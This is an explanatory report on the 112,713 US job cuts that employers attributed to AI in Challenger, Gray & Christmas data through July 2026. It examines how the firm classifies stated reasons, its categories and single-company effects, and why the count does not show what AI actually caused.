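# The 112,713 US job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2026, and whether AI caused them

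## What the 112,713 figure counts and who published it

From January through July 2026, US employers announced plans to eliminate 112,713 jobs for which they gave artificial intelligence (AI) as the reason. The figure comes from the *July 2026 Challenger Report*, released on August 6, 2026, by Challenger, Gray & Christmas (Challenger), a Chicago outplacement firm that employers pay to help dismissed workers find new jobs. Each month, Challenger also tallies job cut announcements, which are public statements or notices of an employer's plans to eliminate jobs, and sorts the jobs by the reason the employer gave. An AI-attributed cut is a job that Challenger files under "Artificial Intelligence" on that basis.

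The figure is direct evidence only of what employers said. People also use it to judge what then happened to the jobs, and what would have happened to them if AI had not been available. The answers to these three questions can differ a great deal, and much of the argument over the figure comes from confusing them.

### A July total in an October headline

The figure is a running total for January through July 2026, updated in each monthly report. The total rose by 10,970 in July, from 101,743 at the end of June.

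The figure returned to the news on October 19 in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), an article by Kiernan Green in a trade publication for personnel managers. Green correctly dated the figure as a count through July, but Challenger, Gray & Christmas had published two newer counts by then. Its *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026), released on September 3, raised the AI total to 116,175. The September count followed on October 1, and CBS News' *U.S. layoffs in 2026 are down nearly 40% from last year* (2026) covered it the same day. By the end of November the AI total was 142,393, according to the Chinese financial news report 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The 112,713 figure therefore covers 2026 through July, not October alone or the year through October, and should be quoted with those months.

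The 112,713 figure counts jobs, although Challenger wrote in its July report that employers had cited AI in 112,713 "job cut announcements", which sounds like separate statements. In the firm's table of reasons, the AI entry is part of a column that adds up to 477,033, the number of jobs in all the cuts announced through July. When the Bronx hospital system Montefiore eliminated 12 nursing positions after adopting new software, Challenger entered 12, not 1, in a neighboring category of the same table for cuts in which AI may have played a part. The number of employers behind the 112,713 must be far smaller, and nobody can work it out from the total.

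The firm's wording also varies. In the July report, it wrote that employers "cited" AI. In its year-end report for 2025, Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026), it wrote that AI "has been responsible for" 54,836 announced layoff plans. Both figures are based on the reasons employers gave, so only "cited" describes them accurately.

### The two firms

Challenger's tables of announced cuts go back to 1989, but they have listed AI separately only since 2023. The firm sells executive coaching and, mainly, outplacement services, which employers buy when they lay people off. A widely quoted monthly report on layoffs is good publicity for that business, so the firm may have an interest in alarming numbers. The report that introduced the 112,713 figure shows little sign of this. Its headline was about a plunge in July layoffs, and Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer,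 commented that "while AI is shifting the labor market, it is not dismantling it." A more serious limitation is that Challenger depends on the reasons employers choose to disclose, and must then decide which of those disclosures amount to naming AI.

Elena Magrini, who raised the main doubt in the October article, is an economist at Lightcast. Lightcast is a labor market analytics firm that sells data and analysis about jobs and skills, a different business from Challenger's. Magrini was therefore discussing a different kind of evidence, and both firms could be right.

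### How large a share

Employers announced 477,033 job cuts from January through July 2026 and attributed 112,713 of them, about 24%, to AI, more than to any other reason. Market and economic conditions came second, with 90,075. AI ranked sixth in 2025.

| Period | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 54,836 | 1,206,374 | 4.5% |
| January–July 2026 | 112,713 | 477,033 | 24% |
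| January–August 2026 | 116,175 | 529,914 | 22% |

AI's share of announced job cuts rose more than fivefold, from 4.5% in 2025 to 24% in the first seven months of 2026, because AI-attributed cuts rose while total cuts fell. AI-attributed cuts rose from about 4,570 a month to about 16,100, or 3.5 times as many. Total announced cuts fell by about a third, from roughly 100,500 a month to 68,100. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would have risen to about 16% instead of 24%.

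The federal government accounts for much of that second change. The 2025 total includes 293,753 cuts that Challenger filed under "DOGE Actions", after the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal workforce and its contracts. Without those cuts, AI's share for 2025 rises to 6.0%, still only about a quarter of its 2026 share, so most of the jump remains. Challenger filed 184,538 cuts under AI from 2023 through July 2026, about 61% of them in the first seven months of 2026.

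The 24% is the share of announced job cuts that employers blamed on AI, not the share of all American layoffs. Neither the 112,713 nor the 477,033 includes dismissals that employers didn't announce.

### Announced, lost, net and caused

An announced cut, a lost job, a net fall in employment and a job lost because of AI are four different things. If an insurer with 5,000 employees announced in March that it would eliminate 400 jobs over two years because AI software could now process routine claims, Challenger would add 400 to its AI total for March.

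Of the 400 jobs, 60 were vacant. Another 50 survived because claims picked up and the insurer dropped that part of the plan. Over two years, 90 disappeared when the people in them retired or resigned and the insurer did not replace them, and the insurer laid off the people in the remaining 200. The insurer therefore cut 290 filled jobs, 200 of them through layoffs. It also hired 150 people into new sales and software jobs in that time, so its employment fell by 140, from 5,000 to 4,860.

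The number of jobs the insurer lost because of AI depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same jobs if AI had not been available. Neither the announcement nor the payroll records show this. Suppose the insurer had been losing customers and would have closed a claims office anyway, eliminating 170 of the 290 jobs. AI would then account for the other 120. We can stipulate the 170 because this example is invented, but nobody observes that number in a real case, and even the company's managers may not know it.

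The count can also miss jobs that AI did eliminate. If the same insurer's legal department left 30 posts empty because a chatbot had taken over the work, AI would have eliminated 30 jobs without adding any to Challenger's count. The actual number of jobs lost to AI could therefore be higher or lower than 112,713.

The real count has the same gaps as the example. CME Group (2026), an exchange operator that publishes notes on economic releases for traders, warns that the cuts in Challenger's report may be unfilled or planned openings, that they may take effect over weeks or months, and that some may never happen. The count also doesn't separate layoffs from attrition, in which an employer doesn't replace someone who leaves. It misses jobs that employers eliminate in small batches over a longer period, which can make the total too low.

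Challenger also noted, in a footnote to its 2025 figures, that some of the reductions were workers who would take early retirement or other special offers to leave. In a footnote to its 2026 figures, it noted that some employers announce a range, or a reduction spread over several years, and that it records the announced figure in such cases. Announced cuts can take years to carry out, and employers can change their plans in the meantime. In November 2026, for example, Procter & Gamble said it plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*).

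News coverage often treats announced cuts as completed ones. In *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), reprinted from The Hill, Inland News Today reported that American employers "shed 75,321 jobs over last month". Employers announced that many cuts in November. Some of those jobs may have ended within the month, but the count does not show how many.

Net employment is further removed from announced cuts because it also depends on hiring. Employers announced 52,881 cuts in August 2026 and 43,281 in September. *US hiring slows and unemployment ticks higher* (Wiseman, 2026) reports Labor Department figures showing that employers still added 133,000 jobs in August and 29,000 in September. Both sets of figures can be right because the payroll numbers measure the net change after all hiring and all departures, whatever their reasons. Growth in total employment therefore doesn't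 prove that nobody lost a job because of AI. A programmer who loses a job is still out of work even if a construction company hires a carpenter and the national total stays the same.

### The grounds for doubt in the October article

Green's headline continued, "the labor data isn't buying it". As evidence, the article cited some of Challenger's own totals and one written statement from Magrini.

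Employers attributed 24% of announced job cuts to AI. Announced cuts for all reasons fell 41% compared with the same months of 2025, and 82% of that decline came from government, where announced cuts dropped from 292,294 to 20,752. Outside government, they fell by about 11%. The smaller total is good evidence against a general surge in announced layoffs, but AI could still have caused nearly all of the 112,713 cuts or very few of them.

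Magrini addressed the question more directly, writing of accounts that AI is replacing workers en masse: "Simply put, we are not seeing that in the ..." The quote includes no figures, so its value as evidence depends on which data Lightcast had examined and whether losses of this size would be visible in them. The denial is also narrower than the headline suggests, because Magrini did not dispute that employers had named AI for 112,713 job cuts, and AI could have eliminated many of those jobs without replacing workers "en masse."

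Green did include the most important caution, that Challenger's count is "not an independent measure of what drove each cut". The article then advised managers on choosing problems that AI might solve and measuring the results. Green also remarked that an AI plan that doesn't specify the work it redesigns looks a lot like ordinary cost cutting. That suspicion is fair, but testing it would require details of particular companies' plans, which a total sorted by stated reason does not include.

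## How Challenger decides that a job cut counts as AI

When Challenger's researchers learn of a planned job cut, they add it to the AI total if they decide that the employer gave AI as the reason. They work from public statements and government filings, according to HR Dive, a trade publication for personnel managers. The filings evidently include WARN notices, the advance notices of large layoffs and closures that US law requires of many employers. Challenger also used a union's press release and a news article to classify one of its July 2026 cases, so CME Group's description of the whole report as sorted layoff data from state labor departments, which receive WARN notices, is too narrow.

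A WARN notice gives the number of jobs and their location, but federal rules don't require the employer to explain the layoff. Challenger therefore often has to find the reason in other sources, such as press releases, staff memos or investor calls.

The number of plans is small enough for people to read them one by one. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) counts nearly 450 plans in that month, just under 400 in September and roughly 350 in March. The average plan in October covered about 340 jobs, but some are far larger, so how Challenger classifies one employer's plan can visibly change a month's figures. Challenger publishes totals by industry, state and reason but names only a few of the employers, so nobody outside the firm can reclassify the 112,713 cuts.

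### One reason for each job

The table of reasons in the July 2026 report from Challenger, Gray & Christmas has 25 rows, including AI, avian flu and legal trouble. The rows add up exactly to the 33,429 cuts announced in July and the 477,033 announced since January, so Challenger counts each job under only one reason. It could still divide an employer's plan between two rows.

Many job-cut plans have several reasons, and Challenger's categories overlap. A company in a weak market might restructure to cut costs and expect AI to take over some of the work. Its cuts would fit under market conditions, restructuring, cost-cutting or AI. Challenger defines only one of the 25 reasons in the July report, "Technological Update (possibly AI)", and gives no rule for choosing among the others.

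In practice, Challenger seems to choose the reason that the employer stresses most. Chemical companies announced 4,975 cuts from January through April 2026, and Blumenfeld, who writes the firm's monthly releases, reported that AI was the primary reason cited but that foreign competition was "also at play". Any of those cuts that Challenger filed under AI count in full as AI cuts, and the table does not list foreign competition as a reason for them.

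### Visa and Montefiore

Challenger described two cases in its July report to show how ambiguous AI attribution can be, and presented the payments company Visa as the straightforward one. Visa confirmed on July 28 that it planned to cut 7% of its workforce, or about 2,600 jobs, mainly in its technology and product teams, Biswas reported for Reuters. Ryan McInerney, the chief executive, told staff in a memo that Visa was improving efficiency so it could reinvest in its best opportunities. He also said the emergence of AI played a key role in the changes Visa had to adapt to, according to Fox Business' *Visa slashes thousands of jobs in efficiency push*. Challenger summarized this as an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work, and counted the cuts under AI.

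The case clearly shows what Visa said, but it is much weaker evidence of what caused the cuts. A person with direct knowledge of the decision called AI a significant factor but not the only one, according to a summary of CNBC's *Visa Is Cutting 7% of Employees in Efficiency Push*. Visa also wanted to invest in services for affluent customers, cross-border payments and expansion into new places. It had its strongest quarter on record, with net revenue up 14%, as NUS BizBeat's *The Visa story is not about layoffs but about two revolutions* pointed out, so falling sales were not the problem. AI may still have played a large role, but some of the 2,600 jobs might have gone anyway, and a single label cannot show that.

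The choice of label also affected July's totals. Challenger did not publish the number of jobs it entered for Visa, but if it entered all 2,600, they made up 24% of the month's 10,970 AI cuts. Filing them under "Cost-Cutting" instead would have lowered the AI figure to 8,370 and raised cost-cutting from 484 to 3,084. AI would still have been the leading reason in July, but its lead over market and economic conditions would have shrunk from 3,010 jobs to 410.

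Challenger's count depends heavily on the wording employers use to explain their cuts. Mastercard, Visa's closest competitor, had announced a cut of about 4% of its global workforce earlier in the year and, according to NUS BizBeat, attributed it to a strategic review, not to AI. By the standard Challenger applied to Visa, Mastercard's cuts would not count as AI-attributed, even if both companies were using AI in the same way.

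The job cuts at Montefiore, the Bronx hospital system, were hard to classify. Montefiore eliminated 12 nursing positions in utilization review, the work of checking whether a patient's care is medically necessary, after it adopted software from the health data company Datavant. The nurses' union, the New York State Nurses Association, announced that the hospital was replacing people with AI software and filed a grievance. If the software counted as AI, the union's new contract would require the hospital to meet with union leaders. Hospital leaders told the local news site Gothamist that the union's description was "misleading".

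Datavant advertises AI tools on its website, but the hospital had not made clear which product it was using, so Challenger, Gray & Christmas filed the 12 jobs under "Technological Update (possibly AI)". The firm uses this category when a company gives new technology as the main reason for a layoff and alludes to AI without tying it directly to the cuts. Montefiore fits that definition only loosely, since the union, not the hospital, brought up AI. Challenger's researchers had to weigh a dispute and look into a supplier's products rather than simply record the employer's stated reason.

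If the union is right, software took over the work of 12 nurses, a more direct case of replacement than anything Visa described. Yet the 112,713 total includes Visa's cuts but not the nurses' jobs. Adding 12 jobs would barely have changed that total, but it would have noticeably raised the count for health care, where Challenger has attributed only 39 cuts to AI since it began tracking the reason, all at a California telehealth provider in October 2025.

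### Ranges, headquarters and cancelled cuts

Challenger records ranges and multi-year reductions as announced, so it counts a plan such as Procter & Gamble's in the month of the announcement. In its July report, the firm doesn't explain which end of a range it enters, or how it avoids counting a job twice when a company announces a long plan and then files WARN notices as each part comes due.

Challenger records job cuts under the location of the employer's headquarters unless the announcement specifies where the layoffs will happen. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report June 2025* (2025) attributes 289,586 cuts to Washington, D.C., for the first half of that year, although many of the federal jobs were in other cities. State figures for AI cuts can mislead in the same way, because a California technology company's cuts may appear under California even if the workers are in Texas.

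Some of the workers counted may be outside the United States. Challenger counts cuts announced by "U.S.-based employers", and Outlook Business, an Indian business magazine, reported that Visa's 7% cut applied to its global workforce. Unless Challenger removed the foreign positions, its US total includes them.

Challenger also doesn't adjust its figures for seasonal patterns, although official statisticians do so for most economic data. CME Group therefore advises comparing a month with the same month a year earlier, not with the month before. Announced job cuts in July 2026 were 27% lower than in June but 46% lower than in July 2025. The seasonal pattern also changes over time. Employers announced an average of 74,733 cuts a month in the fourth quarter from 2003 to 2013, and 42,927 in the following decade. Challenger linked the drop to social media, which made employers look worse if they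 announced layoffs before the holidays.

The firm gives no rule for removing cuts that employers later cancel, and its figures suggest that it leaves them in. In mid-2025 it was already counting 288,628 government job cuts, though it described many of them as in "legal limbo". All 12 monthly totals for 2025 were the same in the July 2026 report as in the January one.

The AI figures show no removals of cancelled cuts either. In Challenger's year-end report for 2025, the AI total since 2023 was 71,825. Adding the 112,713 cuts from 2026 gives 184,538, the cumulative total that the firm published in August. If it had removed cancelled cuts from the earlier years, the August total would have been lower.

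An older guide to economic indicators, O'Reilly's *Corporate Layoff Announcements*, says that Challenger doesn't revise published data. CME Group lists a revision for June 2026, from 45,489 to 45,849, but this looks more like a typing error because two digits are swapped. Challenger does correct mistakes in its own reports. In January 2026, it corrected a comparison of the first 11 months of 2025 with all of 2024, but no employer had changed its plans.

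### The 20,219 cuts that were "possibly AI"

Challenger filed any cuts that AI led to before 2023 under other reasons, so the series can't be used to compare AI-related cuts in 2026 with those in, for example, 2019. Even after 2023, the boundary between AI and other new technology is so uncertain that where it is drawn can change the trend.

In 2025, Challenger filed 54,836 cuts under AI and another 20,219 under "Technological Update (possibly AI)". From January through July 2026, it filed 112,713 under AI and only the 12 Montefiore jobs under "possibly AI". Human Resources Director correctly described the 112,713 as more than double the AI total for all of 2025, but when the two categories are combined, the increase is about 50%.

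| Period or change | AI only | AI plus "possibly AI" |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 54,836 | 75,055 |
| January–July 2025 | 10,375 | 30,594 |
| January–July 2026 | 112,713 | 112,725 |
| Change from all of 2025 | +106% | +50% |
| Change from January–July 2025 | +986% | +268% |

Combining the categories reduces the rise over full-year 2025 from 106% to 50%. Both percentages compare seven months of 2026 with all twelve of 2025, so they understate how fast the numbers grew. A fairer comparison is with the same seven months of 2025, using figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Summer Lull Ends* (2025). On that basis, cuts filed under AI alone rose to nearly 11 times their 2025 level, and cuts in the combined categories rose to about 3.7 times. Most of the difference comes from which category Challenger assigned about 20,000 job cuts to in the spring of 2025.

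Very few employers may have cut these jobs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *May 2025 Job Cuts Up 47% Over Same Month Last Year* (2025) lists exactly 20,000 cuts in the technological category for the year to date. The total was still 20,000 in June, rose by 219 in July and did not change again that year. A round number of that size suggests one very large announcement, or perhaps two or three. Challenger did not name the employers.

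Nobody outside Challenger knows how many of the 20,219 cuts involved AI. Andy Challenger suspected that some did. According to HR Dive, he said in mid-2025 that companies were using the term "technological update" more often than in the previous decade, and that some avoided mentioning AI because they did not want press coverage of it. Considering this category alone, the rise over full-year 2025 is between 50%, if all of the cuts involved AI, and 106%, if none did.

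The fall from 20,219 to 12 is weak evidence that employers stopped hedging and began to name AI openly, though Andy Challenger believes they did. If a single employer accounted for nearly all of the 2025 cuts in the category, the number would have collapsed in 2026 even if no other employer had changed its wording. The firm also added a row for "Technological Update (automation)" in 2026, with 1,353 cuts through July. Some of those might have gone under "possibly AI" a year earlier, but including them only raises the 50% to 52%.

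The two categories have confused readers, and at times the firm itself. In its June 2025 report, Challenger wrote that 20,000 cuts came from technological updates and that 75 "of these" were explicitly due to AI. The report's table lists the 75 in a separate row, in addition to the 20,000. A month later, Fortune (2025) reported more than 10,000 cuts due to AI in July and "an additional 20,219" from technological updates, as if both figures were for July, but only 219 of the 20,219 were new that month.

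### Counting too much and too little

Challenger's label can overstate AI's effect because it applies to whole layoff plans. When AI is one of several causes, as at Visa, each job that Challenger files under AI still counts in full. The label can also cover jobs whose work AI is not yet doing. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who said that employers put AI in the headline of a layoff but say in the details only that they expect AI to cover the work.

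The label can also include jobs that are cut to pay for AI but that AI never takes over. In April 2026, when AI was the top reason for job cuts, Andy Challenger said in a statement quoted by CBS News that the money for the eliminated jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was taking over the jobs. A company that dismisses recruiters to pay for data centers may add to the same total as one that replaces its translators with software.

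Job cuts due to AI can also be hard to separate from cuts due to older kinds of automation. Andy Challenger said that the employers citing AI in November 2026 were tying "AI and automation" to long-term plans, Inland News Today reported. If a manufacturer gives both as its reason, a job lost to a conventional packing robot may be counted under AI.

The label can also understate AI's effect, because an employer may give another reason for cuts that AI helped cause. In October 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company had cut jobs to strengthen its culture and remove layers of management, not because of AI, according to Entrepreneur's *AI and Cost-Cutting Lead to the Worst October Layoffs in 22 Years*. Challenger has not published how it classified those cuts. If it followed Jassy's explanation, the AI total excludes them, whether or not AI reduced the need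 for some of the managers.

Challenger recorded 21,918 job cuts with no stated reason in 2025, equal to 40% of that year's AI total, but only 1,837 from January through July 2026. Even if AI caused all 1,837, counting them would raise the 2026 AI total by less than 2%. Any large undercount in 2026 must therefore come from cuts that employers attributed to other reasons or did not announce.

There is no reason to expect the two kinds of error to cancel out or to stay the same size from year to year. Suppose AI contributes to 10,000 announced cuts every month for two years. If employers name AI for 30% of them in the first year and 80% in the second, Challenger's AI count rises from 3,000 a month to 8,000, although AI's effect has not changed. A rise in the count can come from more cuts due to AI, employers being more willing to mention it, or both.

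The total of all announced cuts doesn't have this weakness, because moving Visa's jobs from one reason to another changes two rows of the table but not July's total of 33,429. The AI row is more useful as a timely record of what employers say in public, since Challenger publishes it within days of the end of each month. Researchers can also use it to find companies to investigate, then check whether they cut the jobs and whether software took over the work.

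It is safer to measure trends by adding the "AI" and "possibly AI" categories together and comparing the same months of different years. The combined total rose from 30,594 in January through July 2025 to 112,725 in the same months of 2026. Moving cuts from one category to the other cannot explain this increase, so employers did attribute many more job cuts to AI in 2026, whether or not AI caused them.

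## The months, industries and companies behind the total

The AI count has grown in bursts, and nearly all of the growth came after June 2025. *Почти 190 тысяч американцев потеряли работу из-за ИИ с 2023 года* (Колиниченко, 2026), on the Russian news site Vesti, reports that Challenger filed about 4,200 job cuts under AI in 2023 (0.6% of all announced cuts), 12,700 in 2024 (1.7%), 54,836 in 2025 (4.5%) and 142,393 from January through November 2026 (21%).

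| Period | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 75 | 744,308 | under 0.1% |
| July 2025 | 10,300 | 62,075 | 17% |
| August 2025 | 0 | 85,979 | 0% |
| September 2025 | 7,000 | 54,064 | 13% |
| October 2025 | 31,039 | 153,074 | 20% |
| November 2025 | 6,280 | 71,321 | 9% |
| December 2025 | 142 | 35,553 | 0.4% |
| January–February 2026 | 12,304 | 156,742 | 8% |
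| March 2026 | 15,341 | 60,620 | 25% |
| April 2026 | 21,490 | 83,387 | 26% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| June 2026 | 14,029 | 45,849 | 31% |
| July 2026 | 10,970 | 33,429 | 33% |
| August 2026 | 3,462 | 52,881 | 7% |
| September 2026 | 3,961 | 43,281 | 9% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |

Some of these AI figures come from subtracting one running total from the next. For 2026, International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026) gives 142,393 AI cuts for the year, including 1,265 for October and 20,992 for November. That leaves 120,136 through September, in line with the rounded 120,100 that Колиниченко reported, and 3,961 for September alone. For 2025, Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *September Job Cuts Fall 37% From August* (2025) gives a running total of 17,375, including 7,000 for September.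 The total at the end of August was therefore 10,375, the same as at the end of July, so the figure for August 2025 is zero.

Job cuts attributed to AI peaked in May 2026, the third month in a row in which AI was the leading reason for cuts, as Fox Business' *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* reported. May accounted for 34% of the 112,713 cuts, and April and May together for 53%. Cuts were even more concentrated in single months in 2024 and 2025. In September 2024, employers attributed 5,600 cuts to AI, according to investingLive's *US net hiring remains negative signaling continued labor market softness* (2024), or about 44% of that year's total. The 31,039 cuts in October 2025, reported in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *October Challenger Report* (2025), made up 57% of that year's total.

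The comparison with 2025 depends on which months are included. From January through July 2026, employers attributed nearly 11 times as many cuts to AI as in the same months of 2025. From January through November, they attributed only 2.6 times as many, because the longer period includes the large total from October 2025. From August through November 2026, they attributed 29,680 cuts to AI, a third fewer than the 44,319 in the same four months of 2025.

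The 112,713 total runs through July, the last of five straight months, beginning in March, in which employers attributed more job cuts to AI than to any other reason. In August, AI fell to fourth place. Human Resources Director put the July total in a headline on October 19, during a month in which employers attributed only 1,265 cuts to AI. The drop after July makes it risky to project the spring's pace forward, but AI may still have been displacing workers in those later months, since a company can announce a plan in May and carry it out in October.

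### The weight of single companies

A few very large announcements could produce swings like these. Challenger does not publish its AI entries one by one, but elsewhere in its tables a single employer can account for most of a figure. Nearly all of the 4,113 telecommunications cuts in August came from one restructuring, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August 2026 Challenger Report* (2026). The same report has a new "Cattle Shortage" row with exactly 2,500 cuts, which appear to be from the meat producer Tyson.

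The delivery company UPS had an even larger effect. In January 2026, it announced 30,000 cuts after ending much of its business with Amazon, according to Trading Economics' *October US Job Cuts Reach 22-Year High*. Those cuts made up 28% of all cuts announced that month and 72% of the 41,748 that transportation companies had announced by the end of July, so one company accounted for most of what could look like an industry-wide increase.

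Amazon announced 16,000 cuts in January, which Trading Economics attributed to a restructuring of its layers of management. Challenger did not publish how it classified them, but it attributed only 12,304 cuts to AI in January and February combined. It must therefore have listed at least 3,696 of Amazon's cuts under another reason, and probably all 16,000. If it listed all of them under other reasons, counting them as AI cuts would raise the AI total by 14%, from 112,713 to 128,713. The way one company explains its cuts, and the way Challenger interprets that explanation, can therefore change the total by more than all of July's AI cuts did.

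It is also unclear whether Challenger counted the 14,000 corporate job cuts Amazon announced in October 2025 as AI cuts. Amazon's chief executive said they were not about AI. If Challenger counted them anyway, they made up 45% of the 31,039 AI cuts it recorded that month.

A company-by-company count gives a higher total. Duarte (2025), in *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs*, had counted more than 170,000 affected employees for 2026 by October 2, compared with Challenger's total of about 120,000 through September. Duarte keeps the list for Programs.com, a website that markets degree programs. It covers layoffs for which a company or major news report directly named "AI or automation", so it can include cuts that Challenger would file under automation or restructuring. The list is a weak source for the true number, but it shows that two counts based on much the same announcements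 can differ by about 40%.

### Technology cuts are not the same as AI cuts

Technology companies announced 149,023 job cuts from January through July 2026, more than any other industry and 31% of all cuts. That figure includes cuts for every stated reason. It overlaps heavily with the 112,713 cuts attributed to AI across all industries, but the size of the overlap is unknown because Challenger, Gray & Christmas did not publish a breakdown of each industry's cuts by reason.

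At least 337 of the cuts attributed to AI in May came from outside the technology industry. Employers in all industries attributed 38,579 cuts to AI that month, according to CME Group, while technology companies announced 38,242 cuts for all reasons. In July, at least 1,103 of the cuts attributed to AI came from outside technology. In the other months through July, technology companies announced enough cuts that they could have accounted for all of those attributed to AI.

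At most 111,273 of the 112,713 AI-attributed cuts were in technology. The true number is almost certainly lower, since chemical companies also named AI as their main reason for cuts early in the year. Technology companies gave some other reason for at least 37,750 of their 149,023 cuts, or about a quarter, so counting all technology layoffs as AI layoffs overstates even what the employers said.

We can't set a useful minimum for technology's share of the AI-attributed cuts, because other industries announced 328,010 cuts, far more than the 112,713 attributed to AI. The best evidence is a July statement by Andy Challenger, who has seen the individual entries, that "AI-related cutting has been limited outside of the Tech sector." It is therefore reasonable to think that technology accounted for a large majority of the AI-attributed cuts, though an exact percentage would be a guess.

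Because the cuts were concentrated in technology companies, the total through July is weak evidence of what was happening in banks, hospitals or shops. Technology companies make and sell AI, spend heavily on it and employ many programmers, whose work AI tools do well, so their cuts could be an early sign of what will happen in other industries. But they also have unusual reasons to talk about AI and to cut payrolls to pay for it, and the total doesn't show which of these explanations matters more.

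### Procter & Gamble, Allstate and the jump in November

In November 2026, AI-attributed cuts rose to 20,992, more than 16 times the October figure and the highest since May. Most came from outside the technology industry this time. Technology companies announced 6,949 cuts for all reasons, 44% fewer than a year earlier, so other industries made at least 14,043 of the AI cuts, or two-thirds. Inland News Today reported that Andy Challenger told The Hill the employers naming AI now included "consumer products makers and insurers".

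The best-known case is Procter & Gamble (P&G), the maker of Tide and Pampers, which plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. 中财网 reported that the company would do so through automation. Blumenfeld mentioned the plan in her release on the November figures but did not say how many jobs Challenger counted for it.

Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, their highest monthly total since at least 2012. They had averaged about 2,600 a month from January through July, so if P&G explains the jump, Challenger recorded roughly 14,000 cuts for the company. That estimate is consistent with the state figures. Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790 cuts, up from 1,380 a year earlier.

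An entry of 14,000 could be the low end of P&G's plan, which would make the high end 21,000 jobs, or the high end, which would make the low end about 9,300. Challenger counted the whole number in November, but the company has four years to carry out the plan. Spread evenly over that period, 14,000 cuts would come to fewer than 300 a month.

The firm very likely attributed most of P&G's cuts to AI. Technology and insurance companies together announced 12,660 cuts in November, so at least 8,332 of the month's AI cuts came from other industries. P&G is the only consumer products company that Blumenfeld named, and Andy Challenger said that such companies were tying AI and automation to their long-term plans. Other employers could in theory have made the 8,332 cuts, but nothing in the firm's comments suggests that they did.

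P&G had also announced cuts in August, when it and the cosmetics company Estée Lauder pushed the consumer products total to 10,057. Challenger listed only 3,462 cuts under AI across all industries that month, so at least 6,595 of the consumer products cuts had another stated reason. P&G may therefore have changed its stated reason within three months, although its August cuts could be among the 3,462. It is also unclear whether the two plans include any of the same jobs. If they do, Challenger may have counted those jobs twice.

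The insurer Allstate poses a similar problem on a smaller scale. 中财网 reported that Allstate was pursuing an AI efficiency project and planned to cut staff, but gave no number. Insurance companies announced 5,711 cuts in November, a record for the industry and slightly more than the 5,459 in November 2008, during the financial crisis. They had averaged about 820 a month from January through October. If Allstate accounts for the increase, Challenger recorded roughly 4,900 cuts for the company, which would fit within the 7,160 cuts in its home state of Illinois. Andy Challenger's remark about insurers suggests that he had these cuts in mind and that the firm counted them under AI.

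If both estimates are right, P&G and Allstate account for about 19,000 of the 20,992 cuts attributed to AI in November, or nine in ten. Employers outside technology did begin to cite AI, which is worth watching because both companies are large employers with ordinary businesses. But the change rests mainly on these two companies and is far from economy-wide. Employers still attributed a third of November's cuts to market and economic conditions, more than they attributed to AI.

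### Why the total fell while the AI count rose

Employers announced far fewer job cuts in 2026 than in 2025, and some coverage contrasted this drop with worries about AI, including CBS News' *Job cuts plunge to a 2-year low despite AI fears, economic shocks* (2026). The figures through July show why the drop doesn't mean that AI is eliminating few jobs, even though one would expect more layoffs if it were eliminating many.

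| Industry | January–July 2025 | January–July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 292,294 | 20,752 | −271,542 |
| Retail | 80,487 | 12,946 | −67,541 |
| Technology | 89,251 | 149,023 | +59,772 |
| All others | 344,351 | 294,312 | −50,039 |
| Total | 806,383 | 477,033 | −329,350 |

Most of the 41% decline came from government, where the mass dismissals of early 2025 did not happen again. That drop is not evidence for or against AI replacing programmers or claims clerks. Without government, announced cuts fell by about 11%, from 514,089 to 456,281.

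Outside government, employers announced 57,808 fewer cuts than a year earlier. Retail more than accounts for that decline, because retailers announced 67,541 fewer cuts. Excluding both government and retail, announced cuts rose by 2%, from 433,602 to 443,335. Retailers had an unusually bad 2025, when bankruptcies and closings of stores and plants rose sharply across the economy. A recovery in retail could easily hide an increase in AI-related cuts in other industries.

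The size of the drop from 2025 also depends on which months are compared. Challenger, Gray & Christmas calculated that cuts outside government were down 15% through August. By the end of November they were down by about 22% or 23%, largely because October 2025 had been so high. And 2025 is a poor baseline even without the federal cuts. Employers outside government announced 646,671 cuts in the first nine months of that year, the most since 2020 and up from 571,503 in the same months of 2024, according to MNI's *Challenger Job Trends This Year Are Higher-Firing, Lower-Hiring* (2025). The figure for the same months of 2026 was about 550,000, only 4% below 2024, so private layoffs had returned to roughly their earlier level.

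The mix of reasons for job cuts changed a great deal. From January through July, employers attributed 102,338 more cuts to AI than in the same months of 2025. If no government agency cited AI, cuts outside government for all other reasons fell by 160,146, or 32%.

Two very different accounts fit these numbers. AI may have caused all 112,713 cuts, with the total still falling because employers cut fewer jobs for other reasons. Without AI, employers outside government would then have announced 343,568 cuts instead of 456,281, a decline from 2025 of 33% instead of 11%. Or employers might have made the same cuts anyway and, a year earlier, attributed them to restructuring or a weak economy. Cuts attributed to other reasons fell by enough for relabeling to explain the entire rise in the AI count. The total would be 456,281 under either account or any mixture of them, so it can't be used to choose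 between them.

### Plans to hire

Challenger also counted 107,500 planned hires that employers announced from January through July 2026, 25% more than in the same months of 2025. Andy Challenger cited the increase when he said AI was not dismantling the labor market.

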